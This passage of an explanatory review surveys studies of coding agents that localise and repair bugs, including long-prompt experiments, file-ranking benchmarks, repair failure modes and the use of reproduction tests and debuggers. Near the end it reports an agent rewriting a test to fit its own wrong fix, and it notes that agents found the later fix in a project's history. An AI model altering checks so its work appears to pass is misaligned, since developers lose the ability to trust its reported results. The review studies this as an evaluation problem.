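| 2 | 19% | 21% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 25% | 30% | 0% |
| 4 | 29% | 37% | 0% |

A file with four faults gives the model four chances to find one, and the third column shows that the actual results were slightly worse than those chances alone would produce. This is a simpler explanation than the one Liu and colleagues suggest, which is that additional faults bring out the model's ability to locate one of them.

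These scores are surprisingly low for faults as simple as a missing bracket. Wrong line numbers may again be part of the reason. In one case GPT-4o wrote the correct replacement for a faulty line but placed it at line 485 instead of line 270, which counted as a miss. Keeping track of line numbers gets harder as a file gets longer, so some of the decline with length may come from misnumbered lines rather than a failure to debug the code.

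### When a very long prompt works

Jiang and colleagues got far better results from prompts of up to a million tokens. Their method had four steps:

1. The model saw the bug report and the names of the project's files and folders, and ranked them by likely relevance.
2. Software added the files to the prompt in that order until it was full, leaving out comments and tests. The files that needed changing were included 98.8% of the time.
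3. The model copied out the relevant code, reasoned about the bug and wrote a repair. It had no tools for searching the project or running code.
4. The model repeated the previous step to produce eight repairs. Software tested them and chose the most common one that remained.

A model that could neither search nor run anything matched an agent on real bugs in large projects. Working from one long prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro fixed 50.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 46.4% when it worked in an agent called CodeAct. However, the long prompt cost an average of $2.60 per task, against $0.87 for the agent, and CodeAct reached 58% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

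In *LongCodeBench*, Gemini 2.5 Pro fixed only 7% of the bugs at a million tokens. Selecting among eight repairs can't explain the gap, because the model still fixed 51% of a sample of 100 tasks without it. The bugs were different, and Gemini may have seen some of the SWE-bench Verified ones during training, since they come from well-known projects. Jiang and colleagues also had the model copy the old code and write its replacement instead of giving line numbers.

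The instructions in the prompt also made a large difference. When the researchers removed the request to reason step by step, the share of bugs that Gemini 1.5 Pro fixed fell from 32% to 9%. Removing the request to copy out the relevant code lowered it to 28%. A low score on a long prompt can therefore result from the instructions as well as the amount of text.

### Whether length or searching causes the drop

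A longer prompt makes the relevant code harder to find, but length might also worsen a model's answers even when there is nothing to search through. To separate these effects, researchers have to keep the task and the relevant information the same and change only the filler.

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, did this with short tasks in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming. They put the information at the start of the prompt, the question at the end, and up to 30,000 tokens of filler in between. They used three kinds of filler:

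- Essays, which a model could confuse with useful text.
- Blank space, which contains almost nothing to distract it.
- Hidden tokens, which the attention calculation ignored. The model could use only the information and the question, but they were as far apart as before.

The models could still find the information. With 30,000 tokens in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B copied out 970 of 1,000 general knowledge problems without error, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%.

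Even hidden filler lowered the scores of the two small models the researchers tested with it. On the programming tasks, which asked for a single function, Llama's score fell from 57% to 7% and Mistral 7B's from 35% to 27%. A prompt with a hidden gap is unlike ordinary text, which may have made Llama's result worse. But both models also did worse with blank space, even when the information came immediately before the question, so length itself caused part of the drop for these models.

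Larger models' scores generally fell much less. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o's programming score fell by 3.1 percentage points and Gemini 2.0's by 1.8. Gemini's score didn't fall steadily with length, since it dropped 11 points with only 7,500 tokens. Its arithmetic score was higher with the filler than without it. These experiments stopped at 30,000 tokens, a small fraction of a million-token window, and the programming tasks involved writing code rather than debugging it.

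Jiang and colleagues provide a rough comparison for real bugs. Besides giving models as much of the project as would fit, they tried having them choose six files first and repair the bug from those alone. Both versions used the same 100 tasks:

| Model | As much of the project as fits | Six chosen files |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51% | 49% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 32% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24% | 29% |
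| MiniMax-Text-01 | 15% | 20% |

The three weaker models did slightly better with six files, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly worse. This fits the idea that long prompts hurt stronger models less, but with 100 tasks, differences of two to five points could easily be due to chance. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of prompt length, because a model that chose the wrong six files lost code it needed.

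A better test would use the same bugs in every condition and give the model the relevant files in four ways: alone, with blank space added, with code from an unrelated project, and with similar code from the same project. If blank space lowered the score, the longer input would be the cause. If the score fell further with similar code, the harder search would explain the additional drop. The test should also let the model answer without line numbers, so that formatting mistakes don't hide a correct repair.

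Running this test on the strongest models of 2026 would be especially useful, since the large drops described here come from small or older ones. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens in long tasks and improves its work by using its own notes. Millions of tokens are more than its context window can hold, so this describes an agent working through many steps, which is a different skill from using a million tokens of code in a single prompt.

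Users who don't know which code matters can shorten a prompt in two stages. Du and colleagues had a model copy out the relevant information, then solve the problem in a new prompt without the filler. When the original prompt contained about 26,000 tokens of essays as filler, this raised Mistral's arithmetic score from 36% to 67%. GPT-4o gained at most four points on a different task, answering questions about a collection of documents. A user could similarly ask for the functions that might be involved in a bug, then paste only those into a new conversation. This works only if the model picks the right functions. In the shop program, a list that left out `read_quantity` would lead back to the wrong fix.

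## Finding the cause in a large project

A coding agent can look for the relevant files itself, so the user no longer has to choose what to paste. To repair a bug, the agent must first find which files, functions or lines contain the cause, a task researchers call fault localisation.

### How an agent searches

Suppose the three files of the shop program belong to a project with hundreds of others. The agent receives the error message and the stack trace, which points to invoice.py. A successful search might go like this:

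1. Read the report. The message shows that invoice.py tried to add text to a number.
2. Search for a term. The failing line adds `cost` to `total`, so the agent searches for `cost`. It finds that the value comes from a function called `cost_of`, which is in pricing.py.
3. Open a file. Nothing in pricing.py turns the quantity into a number.
4. Follow a call. The quantity comes from `read_quantity`. The project has two functions with this name, and the import line in invoice.py shows that it uses the one in form.py.
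5. Form a hypothesis. `read_quantity` returns the customer's input without converting it to a number, which would explain the error.
6. Look again. The agent runs the function to check what type of value it returns, and searches for other files that might need the value to stay as text.

The agent chooses each step after seeing the result of the previous one. It can also stop too early, for example after step 2 with `int(cost)`, which removes the error but leaves the bill wrong.

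### Searching by shared words

An older method ranks all the files in a single step by comparing the words in the bug report with the words in each file. The standard formula is BM25. A file scores points for every word it shares with the report, and rare words count for more. Each repetition of a word adds less than the last, and long files lose points so that they don't rank higher merely because they contain more words.

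If a user writes "The program crashes when it works out the total", the report shares the word "total" with invoice.py, which has the symptom, but no words with form.py, which has the cause. BM25 would therefore rank invoice.py above form.py. Researchers call this mismatch between the vocabulary of reports and code the lexical gap.

*Reformulate, Retrieve, Localize* (Caumartin and Melo, 2025) compared BM25 with an agent on two sets of real bugs. Long Code Arena has 150 bugs in Python, Java and Kotlin, half of which required changes to several files. SWE-bench Lite has 300 Python bugs that each required a change to one file.

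| How often a right file came first | Long Code Arena | SWE-bench Lite |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 with the original report | 32% | 40% |
| BM25 with a rewritten report | 44% | 48% |
| Agent that could also open files | 63% | 73% |

A language model rewrote bug reports by picking out function names, variable names and any code, then adding a short explanation of the bug. For example, its rewrite of a report that the command `pipenv clean` crashed included the function name `get_requirement` and left out template headings such as "Expected result", which match nothing useful in the code.

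The agent started from the BM25 ranking and could read the beginning of any file. It ran on open models with about 30 billion parameters, which often reopened the same file or asked for files that didn't exist. Such requests made up as much as 95% of the total. Even so, the agent ranked a correct file first much more often than BM25 did. Caumartin and Melo warn that the models may have seen some of these projects in training.

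A search can also compare the bug report with a description of each file rather than with the code itself. Caumartin, Chen and Costa (2026), in *Retrieval-Oriented Code Representations in Agentic Bug Localization*, had a language model summarise the role of every file in plain language. A summary of form.py might mention that it asks customers how many items they want, which is closer than the code to how a user would describe the problem. The summaries took up a tenth to a twentieth of the space of the code. Searches using them ranked a correct file in the top five up to 40% more often than searches using only file names and folders. A summary can lead an agent to form.py, but the agent will probably still have to read the code to notice the missing conversion.

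### Scoring a list of files

When a fix involves several files, a single "found" or "not found" doesn't show how much of the agent's answer was right. For example, if three files need changing and an agent names four, two of them correctly, it has missed one file and included two that don't need changing.

- Precision is the share of the named files that are right: 2 of 4, or 0.50.
- Recall is the share of the required files that the agent named: 2 of 3, or 0.67.
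- F1 combines them: 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is about 0.57 here.

A perfect list has an F1 of 1. Unlike an ordinary average, F1 is low whenever either precision or recall is low. An agent that named all 1,000 files in a project would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.003. The average of the two would be about 0.5, but F1 would be only 0.006.

### How much searching helps

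*Exploration Structure in LLM Agents for Multi-File Change Localization* (Fattha, Chua and colleagues, June 2026, revised November 2026) used F1 to measure what an agent gains from access to the project. The study covers 105 issues, meaning bug reports and feature requests, from three Python projects: the automation tool Ansible, the website Open Library and the web browser qutebrowser. Each method had to list the files that the developers changed. The scores leave out tests and lists of changes. Without those files, 83 of the 105 issues involved at least two files.

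| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 with the issue text only | 0.199 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 exploring the project with Python commands | 0.598 |
| The same in a different harness | 0.677 |
| The same with added tools for searching and reading files | 0.695 |
| The same with specialist agents to consult | 0.664 |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with GPT-6.1-Terra | 0.751 |

BM25, which measures word overlap, scored between 0.31 and 0.50, depending on the project and the period. A small model that could search the project did much better than BM25, but the same model did worse than BM25 without access to the project.

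The rise from 0.199 to 0.677 doesn't come from access to the code alone, because the exploring agent also had different instructions and many more turns to think. With the added tools, it read files 17 times and ran 14 searches on an average issue, and used about 850,000 tokens, compared with about 1,000 for a single answer from the issue text.

Without access to the project, Claude Haiku had to rely on what it had learned about these projects in training. Of the paths it listed, 36% pointed to source files that didn't exist and that the fix didn't create. In Open Library, for example, it often gave the folder as `catalog` instead of `openlibrary/catalog`. With the search tools, that share fell to 1%.

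Memory of the fixes can't explain why the agents did so well. On a group of 19 Ansible issues from 2026, after Claude Haiku's training data ends, the model's F1 rose from 0.322 with the text alone to 0.799 when it could explore with Python commands.

Once the agent could explore, more elaborate designs hardly helped. Adding search tools made no significant difference, because the model wrote equivalent commands in Python without them. Adding specialist agents that had each read one part of the project in advance slightly lowered the score.

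The methods produced good lists of files much more often than complete ones. Codex named every required file for only 50 of the 105 issues, and Claude Haiku with the search tools did so for about 51. One reason was that some documentation files were hard to predict. In Ansible, where the documentation is ordinary prose and the issues didn't mention it, Codex found only 23% of the documentation files. It found 91% in qutebrowser, where most of the changes were to a page that software generates from a settings file. New files were also hard to predict, and the best methods gave the correct path for 3 of the 10 source files that the fixes created.

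These scores measure something slightly different from finding a bug's cause. Some of the issues were requests for new features, and a documentation page may need an update even if it didn't cause a failure.

### When a fix involves many files

The largest drop in file-finding between easy and hard issues comes from *MM-IssueLoc* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, July 2026), a benchmark of 652 issues with images, such as screenshots, from 608 projects. With GPT-5.2, the coding agent OpenHands found the right files for 83.10% of the easy issues but only 2.84% of the hard ones.

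Much of this drop follows from the scoring. An issue's difficulty depended on how many files the developers had changed, and the agent succeeded only if its first ten guesses included all of them. As with programs that have several faults, each additional file gives the agent another chance to miss one. An agent with an independent 80% chance of finding each file would succeed on 33% of issues with five files and 11% of those with ten. If the developers changed more than ten files, the agent could not succeed.

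The agent also had little opportunity to search. Its instructions limited it to reading two or three files and taking eight actions. In the study by Fattha and colleagues, Claude Haiku took about 38 actions per issue when it had the search tools. The 2.84% therefore shows how hard it is to list every file after a brief search, and an agent that could search longer could do better.

On SWE-bench Verified, which has few images, the same agent with the same model had every required file in its top five for 90.20% of the tasks. The number of files that need changing seems to explain the gap between the two benchmarks better than the presence of images, though Zhan and colleagues take the gap as evidence that agents have trouble with images. According to Caumartin and colleagues, 85.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified require changes to only one file, which may also help explain why finding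 the code is the least common reason for failure there. The easy issues in MM-IssueLoc also have images, and the agent did almost as well on them as on SWE-bench Verified.

Removing the images lowered the agent's overall score by only 0.31 percentage points. This result can't show whether the images were unnecessary or the agent failed to use them.

### From the right file to the right lines

An agent that opens the right file may still blame the wrong code in it. The most detailed evidence on this comes from *DISTDEBUG-BENCH* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 120 real failures from 11 distributed systems. These are programs that run on several computers at once and have to keep them coordinated. The systems include Kubernetes, Kafka and Elasticsearch, and such software can have millions of lines of code.

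The agent receives the failure report, any logs or other evidence included with it, and the code from before the fix. It has to identify the file, function and line numbers of each block of code that caused the failure, but it doesn't write a fix. To create the answer key, three people independently studied every bug and its fix, then agreed on the causal blocks. They marked 219 blocks, with a median length of four lines. In 55 of the 120 failures, the cause included more than one block, and in 29 it spanned several files.

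In 82 of the reports, the title and description didn't mention the exact function at fault, and 75 reports had no usable stack trace. Among the 45 failures that had one, the first of the system's own files in the trace contained the cause in only 13. In 26, that file and the cause were in different components, much as the shop's crash in invoice.py began in form.py.

Jiang and colleagues tested 13 models in the same simple harness, with three attempts per failure. "Coverage" in this table means recall, the average share of the marked files or blocks that the agent named:

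| Model | File coverage | Block coverage | Block precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 86.1% | 72.6% | 46.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.5% | 71.8% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.2% | 70.0% | 37.3% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 76.7% | 59.5% | 45.5% |
| o4-mini | 64.2% | 42.1% | 37.3% |

The top three models are too close to rank with confidence. All three identified the right file considerably more often than the right block, and they also named a lot of other code. GPT-6 Astra named an average of 3.3 blocks per diagnosis, and more than half of what it named was not part of the marked cause. Its answer would give a developer a short list to check that includes most of the cause.

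An answer key like this could be unfair to an agent that gives a different but equally good explanation. To check how often this happened, Jiang and colleagues examined 20 diagnoses by GPT-5.4 that had missed every marked block. Sixteen were wrong or incomplete, and four explained the failure correctly but blamed a different place in the code. In a broader check, two AI reviewers agreed that only 4.5% of the missed blocks should have counted as found. Counting those blocks would raise block coverage by about 2.3 percentage points.

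A small experiment suggests that better diagnoses also help a repair agent edit the right code. On six bugs, the agent edited the causal code in 9 of 18 attempts when it received a diagnosis with high coverage, in 2 of 18 when it received no diagnosis, and in none when the diagnosis had missed the cause. The experiment didn't test whether the repairs worked.

All 120 bugs are public, so the models may have read about them in training. In a test on 66 reports that didn't contain the exact names of the file or function, GPT-5.4 named 21% of the causal functions from the report alone, compared with 47% when it could search the project. Some of the 21% may come from memory, and some from other clues in the reports. In early runs, agents also found the later fix in the project's history. The researchers removed that part of the history and repeated the attempts that their checks had flagged.

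### What a good report is worth

The best predictor of success was whether the report mentioned the function at fault. These are the results for failures without a stack trace:

| Block coverage | Function named (16 failures) | No code reference (42 failures) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.8% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 82.8% | 44.9% |

The newer model did better in both columns and improved more on the reports without code references, which narrowed the difference between the columns from 38 to 29 percentage points.

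Bug reports may be hardest to diagnose when they mention no relevant code but include a stack trace from another component. GPT-5.2-Codex covered only 14.3% of the causal blocks in these cases, less than when it had no stack trace at all. A misleading stack trace could be worse than none, but seven such failures are too few to be sure.

Naming the function in a bug report probably helps, but less than these figures imply. Someone who can name the right function has often done part of the debugging already, and the bugs that people can partly diagnose may be easier ones. A fairer test would give agents the same reports with and without the function's name.

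### A plausible wrong turn

One of the 120 failures, which involves ZooKeeper, shows how an agent can find a convincing explanation in the wrong part of a project. ZooKeeper keeps shared data consistent across a group of servers. One server leads and the others follow. Each keeps a database in memory, records new changes in a log on its disk, and sometimes saves a copy of the whole database, called a snapshot. If the leader disappears, the servers elect a new one, which requires a majority of them.

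The bug came from an attempt to make leader elections faster. In Apache ZooKeeper's *ZOOKEEPER 2678*, a user with a 3.4 GB snapshot reported that the servers could take well over five minutes to recover after losing their leader. Each server was clearing its database and reloading it from disk before the election started. The developers changed the code to keep the database in memory.

A later bug report from Apache ZooKeeper, number 2845, describes what could then go wrong with three servers, A, B and C:

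1. C is the leader and writes a new change to its log. A and B restart before they receive it.
2. A and B form a new majority without the change.
3. C rejoins them. The database it kept in memory doesn't contain the change either, so the servers appear to agree, and the change stays in C's log.
4. C restarts later, rebuilds its database from disk and applies the change in the log. It now has data that A and B lack.

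The symptom appears only at step 4, possibly long after the mistake. The cause is a few lines in the function `ZooKeeperServer.shutdown`, which kept the old database when a server stopped. But the bug report is mostly about elections and disagreement between servers, which ZooKeeper handles in the folder `server/quorum`. The faulty function is in the parent folder, `server`, so an agent that searches only `server/quorum` won't find the right file, whatever terms it uses.

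GPT-5.3-Codex began two attempts with almost the same searches, for code that retains the database. In one, it moved on to the code that synchronises the servers and wrongly blamed that. In the other, it also searched for "clear" and "shutdown", which led it to the right function and the cause.

Jiang and colleagues call this behaviour tunnel vision. The agent settles early on an explanation that fits the report, then collects more evidence for it instead of considering others. In this case, though, the agent may have been partly right, because one version of the answer key printed in the paper also marks a second block, in `server/quorum`.

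Another ZooKeeper failure has a similar pattern without this complication. The model Hunyuan3 searched the same server logs in two attempts. In the first, it searched for messages about elections and named the code that manages connections as the cause. In the second, it searched for the word "Exception", found the relevant error and then identified the right function.

### How often agents change course

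Jiang and colleagues measured how often agents move away from their first idea by comparing the first two source files each agent inspected with the files in its final diagnosis. They counted a run as a "late recovery" if the two sets had no files in common. Late recoveries made up 26 of 124 runs (21%), but only 9 of the 80 runs that succeeded.

A low rate isn't necessarily a bad sign, because an agent that opens the right file first has no reason to leave it. The 44 failed runs are more informative. In 27 of them, the final diagnosis included a file that the agent had opened at the start. This fits tunnel vision, although some of these agents may have had the right file and blamed the wrong lines. In the other 17, the agent moved on to another wrong answer, so being willing to look elsewhere was not enough in those runs.

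The figures are also weak evidence about the strongest models, because 103 of the 124 runs used the OpenCode harness, which the researchers didn't use with GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

The test conditions may have encouraged agents to settle on an explanation early. Their instructions discouraged long tests and anything that required running services over a network, so they mostly had to judge an explanation by reading code. An agent working on the shop program can run `read_quantity` and see what it returns. Reproducing the ZooKeeper failure would mean stopping and starting three servers in the right order. Without doing so, a wrong explanation can look as good as the right one. The models also ran at a medium reasoning setting, and GPT-6 Astra made only nine calls per diagnosis on average. Jiang and colleagues didn't test whether it would find more at a higher setting.

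### Different answers on different runs

The same agent can diagnose the same bug correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Jiang and colleagues called a bug "flaky" for a model if block coverage differed by more than 20 percentage points across the model's three attempts. GPT-6 Astra had 14 flaky bugs out of 120, Claude Opus 5.5 had 19, GPT-5.5 had 23 and DeepSeek V4 Flash had 36.

Vague reports made the results less stable. With GPT-5.5, 12 of the 42 failures with no code reference and no stack trace were flaky, compared with 2 of the 16 where the report named the function. One likely reason is that the agent has to come up with its own search terms, and small early differences can lead it to different parts of the project. For 29 of the 120 bugs, GPT-5.4's three attempts did not all start with the same source file.

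Running an agent several times would help only modestly. Always picking the best of three attempts would raise GPT-6 Astra's block coverage from 72.6% to 76.5%, and GPT-5.5's from 70.0% to 76.7%, but in practice nobody knows in advance which attempt is best. GPT-6 Astra's best attempt still missed most of the causal code that it missed overall, so bad luck in a single run explains only a small part of its failures. Repeated runs could still serve as a warning, since a user who gets three different diagnoses has good reason not to trust any of them yet.

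Jiang and colleagues recommend changing the harness to add search tools that also return related code from elsewhere in the project, separate contexts for competing explanations, and a second agent to check whether a diagnosis explains the whole failure. They haven't tested these ideas, and Fattha and colleagues found that neither better search tools nor specialist agents helped Claude Haiku much. But in that study the model only had to list files, and a harness that makes an agent compare several explanations might help more when the hard part is choosing between them.

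## Writing a repair and checking that it works

An agent that has traced the shop's crash to form.py can fix it with one call to `int()`. That is enough in the three-file version, but in a project with hundreds of files the repair also has to fit code and rules that the bug report doesn't mention. Another file may still need the quantity as text, or the project may have a shared function for converting form input that the repair should use. The repair should also handle unusual input, such as a blank answer, which makes `int()` crash. Existing tests may check that `read_quantity` returns text, and the agent then has to decide whether the tests or its own change is wrong.

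### Where repairs go wrong

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed evidence on failed repairs in *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues*. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 attempt each of 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Verified three times. The models worked in mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness that lets them search, edit and run a project by typing commands, and had no access to the official tests.

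Of the 900 attempts, 657 passed all the tests and 243 failed. Three of the researchers examined the failures independently, comparing each patch with the developers' own fix and reading the log of what the model had done. They assigned each failure to the earliest stage at which the attempt went decisively wrong:

| Stage | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a strategy and working out its logic | 90 | 37% |
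| Understanding the problem | 71 | 29% |
| Passing the official tests | 61 | 25% |
| Finding the code | 17 | 7% |
| Carrying out the edit | 4 | 2% |

(The paper's abstract ranks finding the code as the stage with the fewest failures, but carrying out the edit had fewer.)

The most common mistake in the largest group was a partial fix. In one task, a user of the astronomy library Astropy wanted to save tables with extra header rows. Claude changed the code that writes tables but not the code that reads them. Astropy then crashed when loading a table it had just saved, because it treated the new headers as numbers. The request mentioned only writing, so Claude had to infer that the reading code also needed to change.

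Other patches changed far more than necessary. Sphinx, a program that produces documentation, needed to notify its extensions whenever one document included another. GPT-5 copied more than 100 lines from a separate library, Docutils, into Sphinx and modified them, so the copy would not receive later corrections to Docutils. The developers instead put a small wrapper around an existing function.

Of the 71 failures to understand the problem, 44 involved a misreading or missing knowledge of the subject. One Django task concerned a type of web request for a page's headers without the page itself. Gemini's patch removed the page but could leave a header that wrongly gave the page's length as zero. The developers removed that header too, as the web's standards require.

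In the other 27 failures, nine for each of the three models, the model followed a misleading suggestion in the issue or an old note in the code. For example, a function in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, needed a starting threshold higher than every score in the data. The person who reported the issue suggested capping thresholds at 1 when the scores were probabilities. Gemini added the cap, with an exception that set the threshold to 2 if the highest score was already 1. The developers used infinity, which is higher than any score and needs no exceptions. Jiang and colleagues recommend instructing agents to treat users' suggestions as unproven. They didn't test this instruction, though the experiments with wrong diagnoses in short programs also suggest it.

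Failed edits were rare but could lead a model to abandon a good repair. In another scikit-learn task, GPT-5 found the right fix, but its editing command matched nothing in the file and reported no error. The bug was still there on the next run, so GPT-5 treated the fix as wrong and switched to a worse one.

### Patches that fail the official tests

In 21 of the 61 failures at the testing stage, the patch had a real fault, such as a side effect elsewhere in the project. For example, one bug made the Astropy library convert low-precision decimal numbers to a more precise format. Claude's patch converted everything except decimal and complex numbers, which fixed the bug but also changed true/false values into numbers. An existing test caught this. The developers' rule was to convert only whole numbers.

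In the other 40, Jiang and colleagues judged the patch correct and the test too strict. In one Django task about the maximum length of a text box, Claude stored the length as text and the test required a number, although both produce the same web page. Counting all 40 as successes would raise the overall success rate from 73% to 77%.

Some of these judgements are debatable. In another Django task, the issue described one type of error, but the hidden tests also required the code to handle a second, related type. Jiang and colleagues consider this requirement unfair, but a careful developer might have covered both types. All three models did so when the researchers warned them that hidden tests might go beyond the description.

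### Why finding the code was easier here

Only 7% of these failures began at the step of finding the code, whereas the best models in *DISTDEBUG-BENCH* missed more than a quarter of the causal blocks. Those models were newer, so the difference probably comes from the tasks and the scoring.

The SWE-bench Verified tasks were fairly small. According to the benchmark's estimates, an experienced engineer who already knew the project could fix 91 of the 100 in under an hour, and none would take more than four hours. The tasks came from Python libraries and tools, where most fixes change a single file. The *DISTDEBUG-BENCH* failures came from distributed systems, and most of the reports didn't name the function at fault.

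The two studies also differ in what they count as a failure to find the code. Jiang and colleagues counted one only if the agent had neither opened nor changed a place that needed editing. For example, one Django task required a new option for every kind of database constraint, and the models added it to the main constraints but overlooked one in a separate folder for the PostgreSQL database. The researchers classified the Astropy patch that left out the reading code as a partial fix, but a benchmark that scores individual blocks of code might well have counted it as a failure to find the code.

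### How an agent checks its repair

A programmer or agent can check a repair in four steps:

1. Write a test that fails because of the bug.
2. Change the code.
3. Run the new test again, which should now pass.
4. Run the rest of the test suite to see whether anything else has broken.

The test in step 1 is a reproduction test. For the shop program, it could look like this:

```python
from unittest.mock import patch
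from form import read_quantity
from pricing import cost_of

def test_three_items_cost_15():
    with patch("builtins.input", return_value="3"):
        assert cost_of(read_quantity()) == 15
```

The `patch` line always supplies "3" in place of the customer's answer. The name `patch` here is unrelated to a patch that repairs code. The last line fails unless the cost is 15.

| Version of the program | Cost | Test |
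|---|---|---|
| Original | "33333" | Fails |
| `int()` added in invoice.py | "33333" | Fails |
| `int()` added in pricing.py | 15 | Passes |
| `int()` added in form.py | 15 | Passes |

The bad fix in invoice.py fails the test, though it would have passed one that only checked for a crash. The last two versions both pass, even though the repair in pricing.py leaves the quantity as text for every other file that uses it.

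Researchers consider a reproduction test valid if it fails on the faulty code and passes once the developers' fix is applied, and they call this a fail-to-pass test. An agent working on a new bug doesn't have the developers' fix, so it can confirm only that the test fails and has to judge whether the bug is causing the failure.

Steps 3 and 4 check different things, and *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) recommends reporting their results separately. The new test shows that one example of the bug is gone, and the old tests show that the behaviour they cover still works. However, a test may run the changed line without checking its result.

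### How often models can reproduce a bug

*SWE-Tester* (Soni, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) trained five small open models to write reproduction tests, using past GitHub code changes that included tests. To evaluate them, it had each model write up to 32 candidate tests for each of 433 issues from Python projects. Software discarded candidates that introduced errors such as invalid syntax or that passed on the faulty code, then chose the remaining candidate most like the others.

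The best model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, reproduced 14% of the issues, up from 10% before the extra training. About 85% of its edits fitted the test file, so its main difficulty was deciding what to test.

Success rates varied widely by project, from 100% for flask, a small framework for building websites, to below 4% for Sphinx and 0% for seaborn, a library for drawing charts. Soni and colleagues attribute the low rates to software that is hard to set up and to the amount of code a model has to read. However, SWE-bench Verified contains only one flask task and two seaborn tasks, so the 100% and 0% rates could easily be due to chance. The Sphinx result, apparently one success in 28 tasks, is better evidence that some projects are harder.

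Larger models are much better at writing tests that reproduce a bug. *SWE-Doctor* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested three specialised test-writing tools with GPT-5.4 on 100 bugs from SWE-bench Verified, and the tools produced valid reproduction tests for 42, 50 and 70 of them. *A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench* (Filippelli, Taherkhani and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that models with stronger reasoning less often failed because they lacked technical or problem-specific context.

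These agents all started from a report of what was wrong. In *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), agents had to find the bugs in web applications themselves before fixing them. The best of 15 agents succeeded on 59% of the 200 tasks.

### When checking fails

An agent can't test a repair if it can't run the project. *Debug2Fix* (Garg and Huang, 2026) gave coding agents a debugger and examined 50 Java bugs that GPT-5 still failed to fix. In 18 of them, the debugging session never started, for example because the project wouldn't build. The agent then has to rely largely on reading the code.

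Other failures occur only under conditions that are hard to recreate, such as the sequence of server restarts in the ZooKeeper bug. Failures that depend on timing can disappear by chance. If a bug shows up in one run out of 100, a useless repair has a 99% chance of passing a single test run. The chance that it passes every run falls below 5% only after about 300 runs.

A valid test can still lead to an incomplete repair. In one of the Django tasks that Guo and colleagues studied, Chinese characters appeared as codes such as `\u4e2d` on pages for editing data and pages for viewing it. The generated test covered only the editing pages. The agent fixed those and stopped when the test passed, so the viewing pages still showed the codes. The repair in pricing.py has the same weakness, because the test passes while the problem remains elsewhere.

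This may be why specialised tests didn't help agents write better repairs. With its own simple tests, mini-SWE-agent fixed 74 of the 100 bugs. With tests from the three specialised tools, it fixed 71, 71 and 73. These small differences could be due to chance, but there was no sign of improvement, even for the bugs where the specialised test was valid.

A test can also reject a good repair, for instance by requiring the exact wording of a message. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores tests on whether they accept correct patches and reject incorrect ones, as well as on whether they reproduce the bug. It uses 82,579 patches written by coding agents. Training a model on tests that scored well also improved its repairs.

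Agents often write tests as they work, without being told that a test must first fail on the faulty code. *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (2026) examines what these tests prove. If a test would have passed before the repair, passing it afterward is not evidence that the repair worked.

An agent can even change a test to suit its repair. Garg and Huang describe a bug in Faker, a library that generates made-up data. The library crashed when asked for a date within the past week. An agent without a debugger went through many rounds of adding print statements, then rewrote the related test and submitted a wrong fix. An agent with a debugger saw that a function meant to return the current time was returning 1 January 1970, and fixed the bug.

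Guo and colleagues tried to prevent partial repairs by having the agent write a separate test for each requirement in the bug report. The agent ran these tests in a debugger, recorded where the values went wrong, and used those notes to write the patch. Averaged over five models, the method fixed 75.7% of the bugs from SWE-bench Verified and 59.4% of those from the harder SWE-bench Pro. On SWE-bench Pro, it beat two simpler agents by 8 to 9 percentage points. Removing either the separate tests or the debugging notes made the results significantly worse.

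### Whether a debugger helps

A debugger lets a programmer pause a running program at a chosen line, called a breakpoint, look at the values of variables, and then continue one line at a time. In the shop program, pausing at the last line of pricing.py would show that `quantity` holds the text "3". An agent can get the same information by adding a print statement and running the program again, so the main question is whether a debugger offers anything more.

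In early tests, access to a debugger helped some models repair bugs. In *debug-gym*, Yuan, Moss and colleagues (2025) tested agents on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, with and without Python's debugger, pdb. The debugger raised the success rate from 37% to 48% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 11% to 30% for o1-preview, but GPT-4o's rate fell from 19% to 17%. When GPT-4o received the debugger only after five attempted repairs, its rate was 24%.

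However, the agents without pdb could only view files, run the tests and make up to ten edits, and adding a print statement counted as an edit. The debugger may therefore have helped mainly by letting agents inspect values without using up an edit.

Garg and Huang's agents could already run commands freely. The researchers added a debugger in three ways and tested each on 186 Java bugs:

| Bugs fixed | GPT-5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
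|---|---|---|---|
| No debugger | 60% | 71% | 76% |
| Agent operates the debugger itself | 61% | 70% | 65% |
| Second agent operates it and answers questions | 64% | 76% | 78% |
| The same, with no editing until the agent has asked one | 73% | 82% | 85% |

The second agent kept the details of operating the debugger out of the main agent's context. The largest gains came from the rule in the last row. The researchers didn't test a similar rule without a debugger, so some of the improvement may come from making the agent investigate before it edits. In 17 of GPT-5's 50 failures, the main agent wrote a wrong or incomplete fix even though the debugging agent had given it correct information about the running program.

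A different design might make debuggers easier for agents to use. *Empowering Autonomous Debugging Agents with Efficient Dynamic Analysis* (2026) describes a debugger that works with whole function calls instead of single lines. A basic agent using this debugger and Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed 63.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Adding the debugger to two existing agents improved their results by 6.2% to 18.5%.

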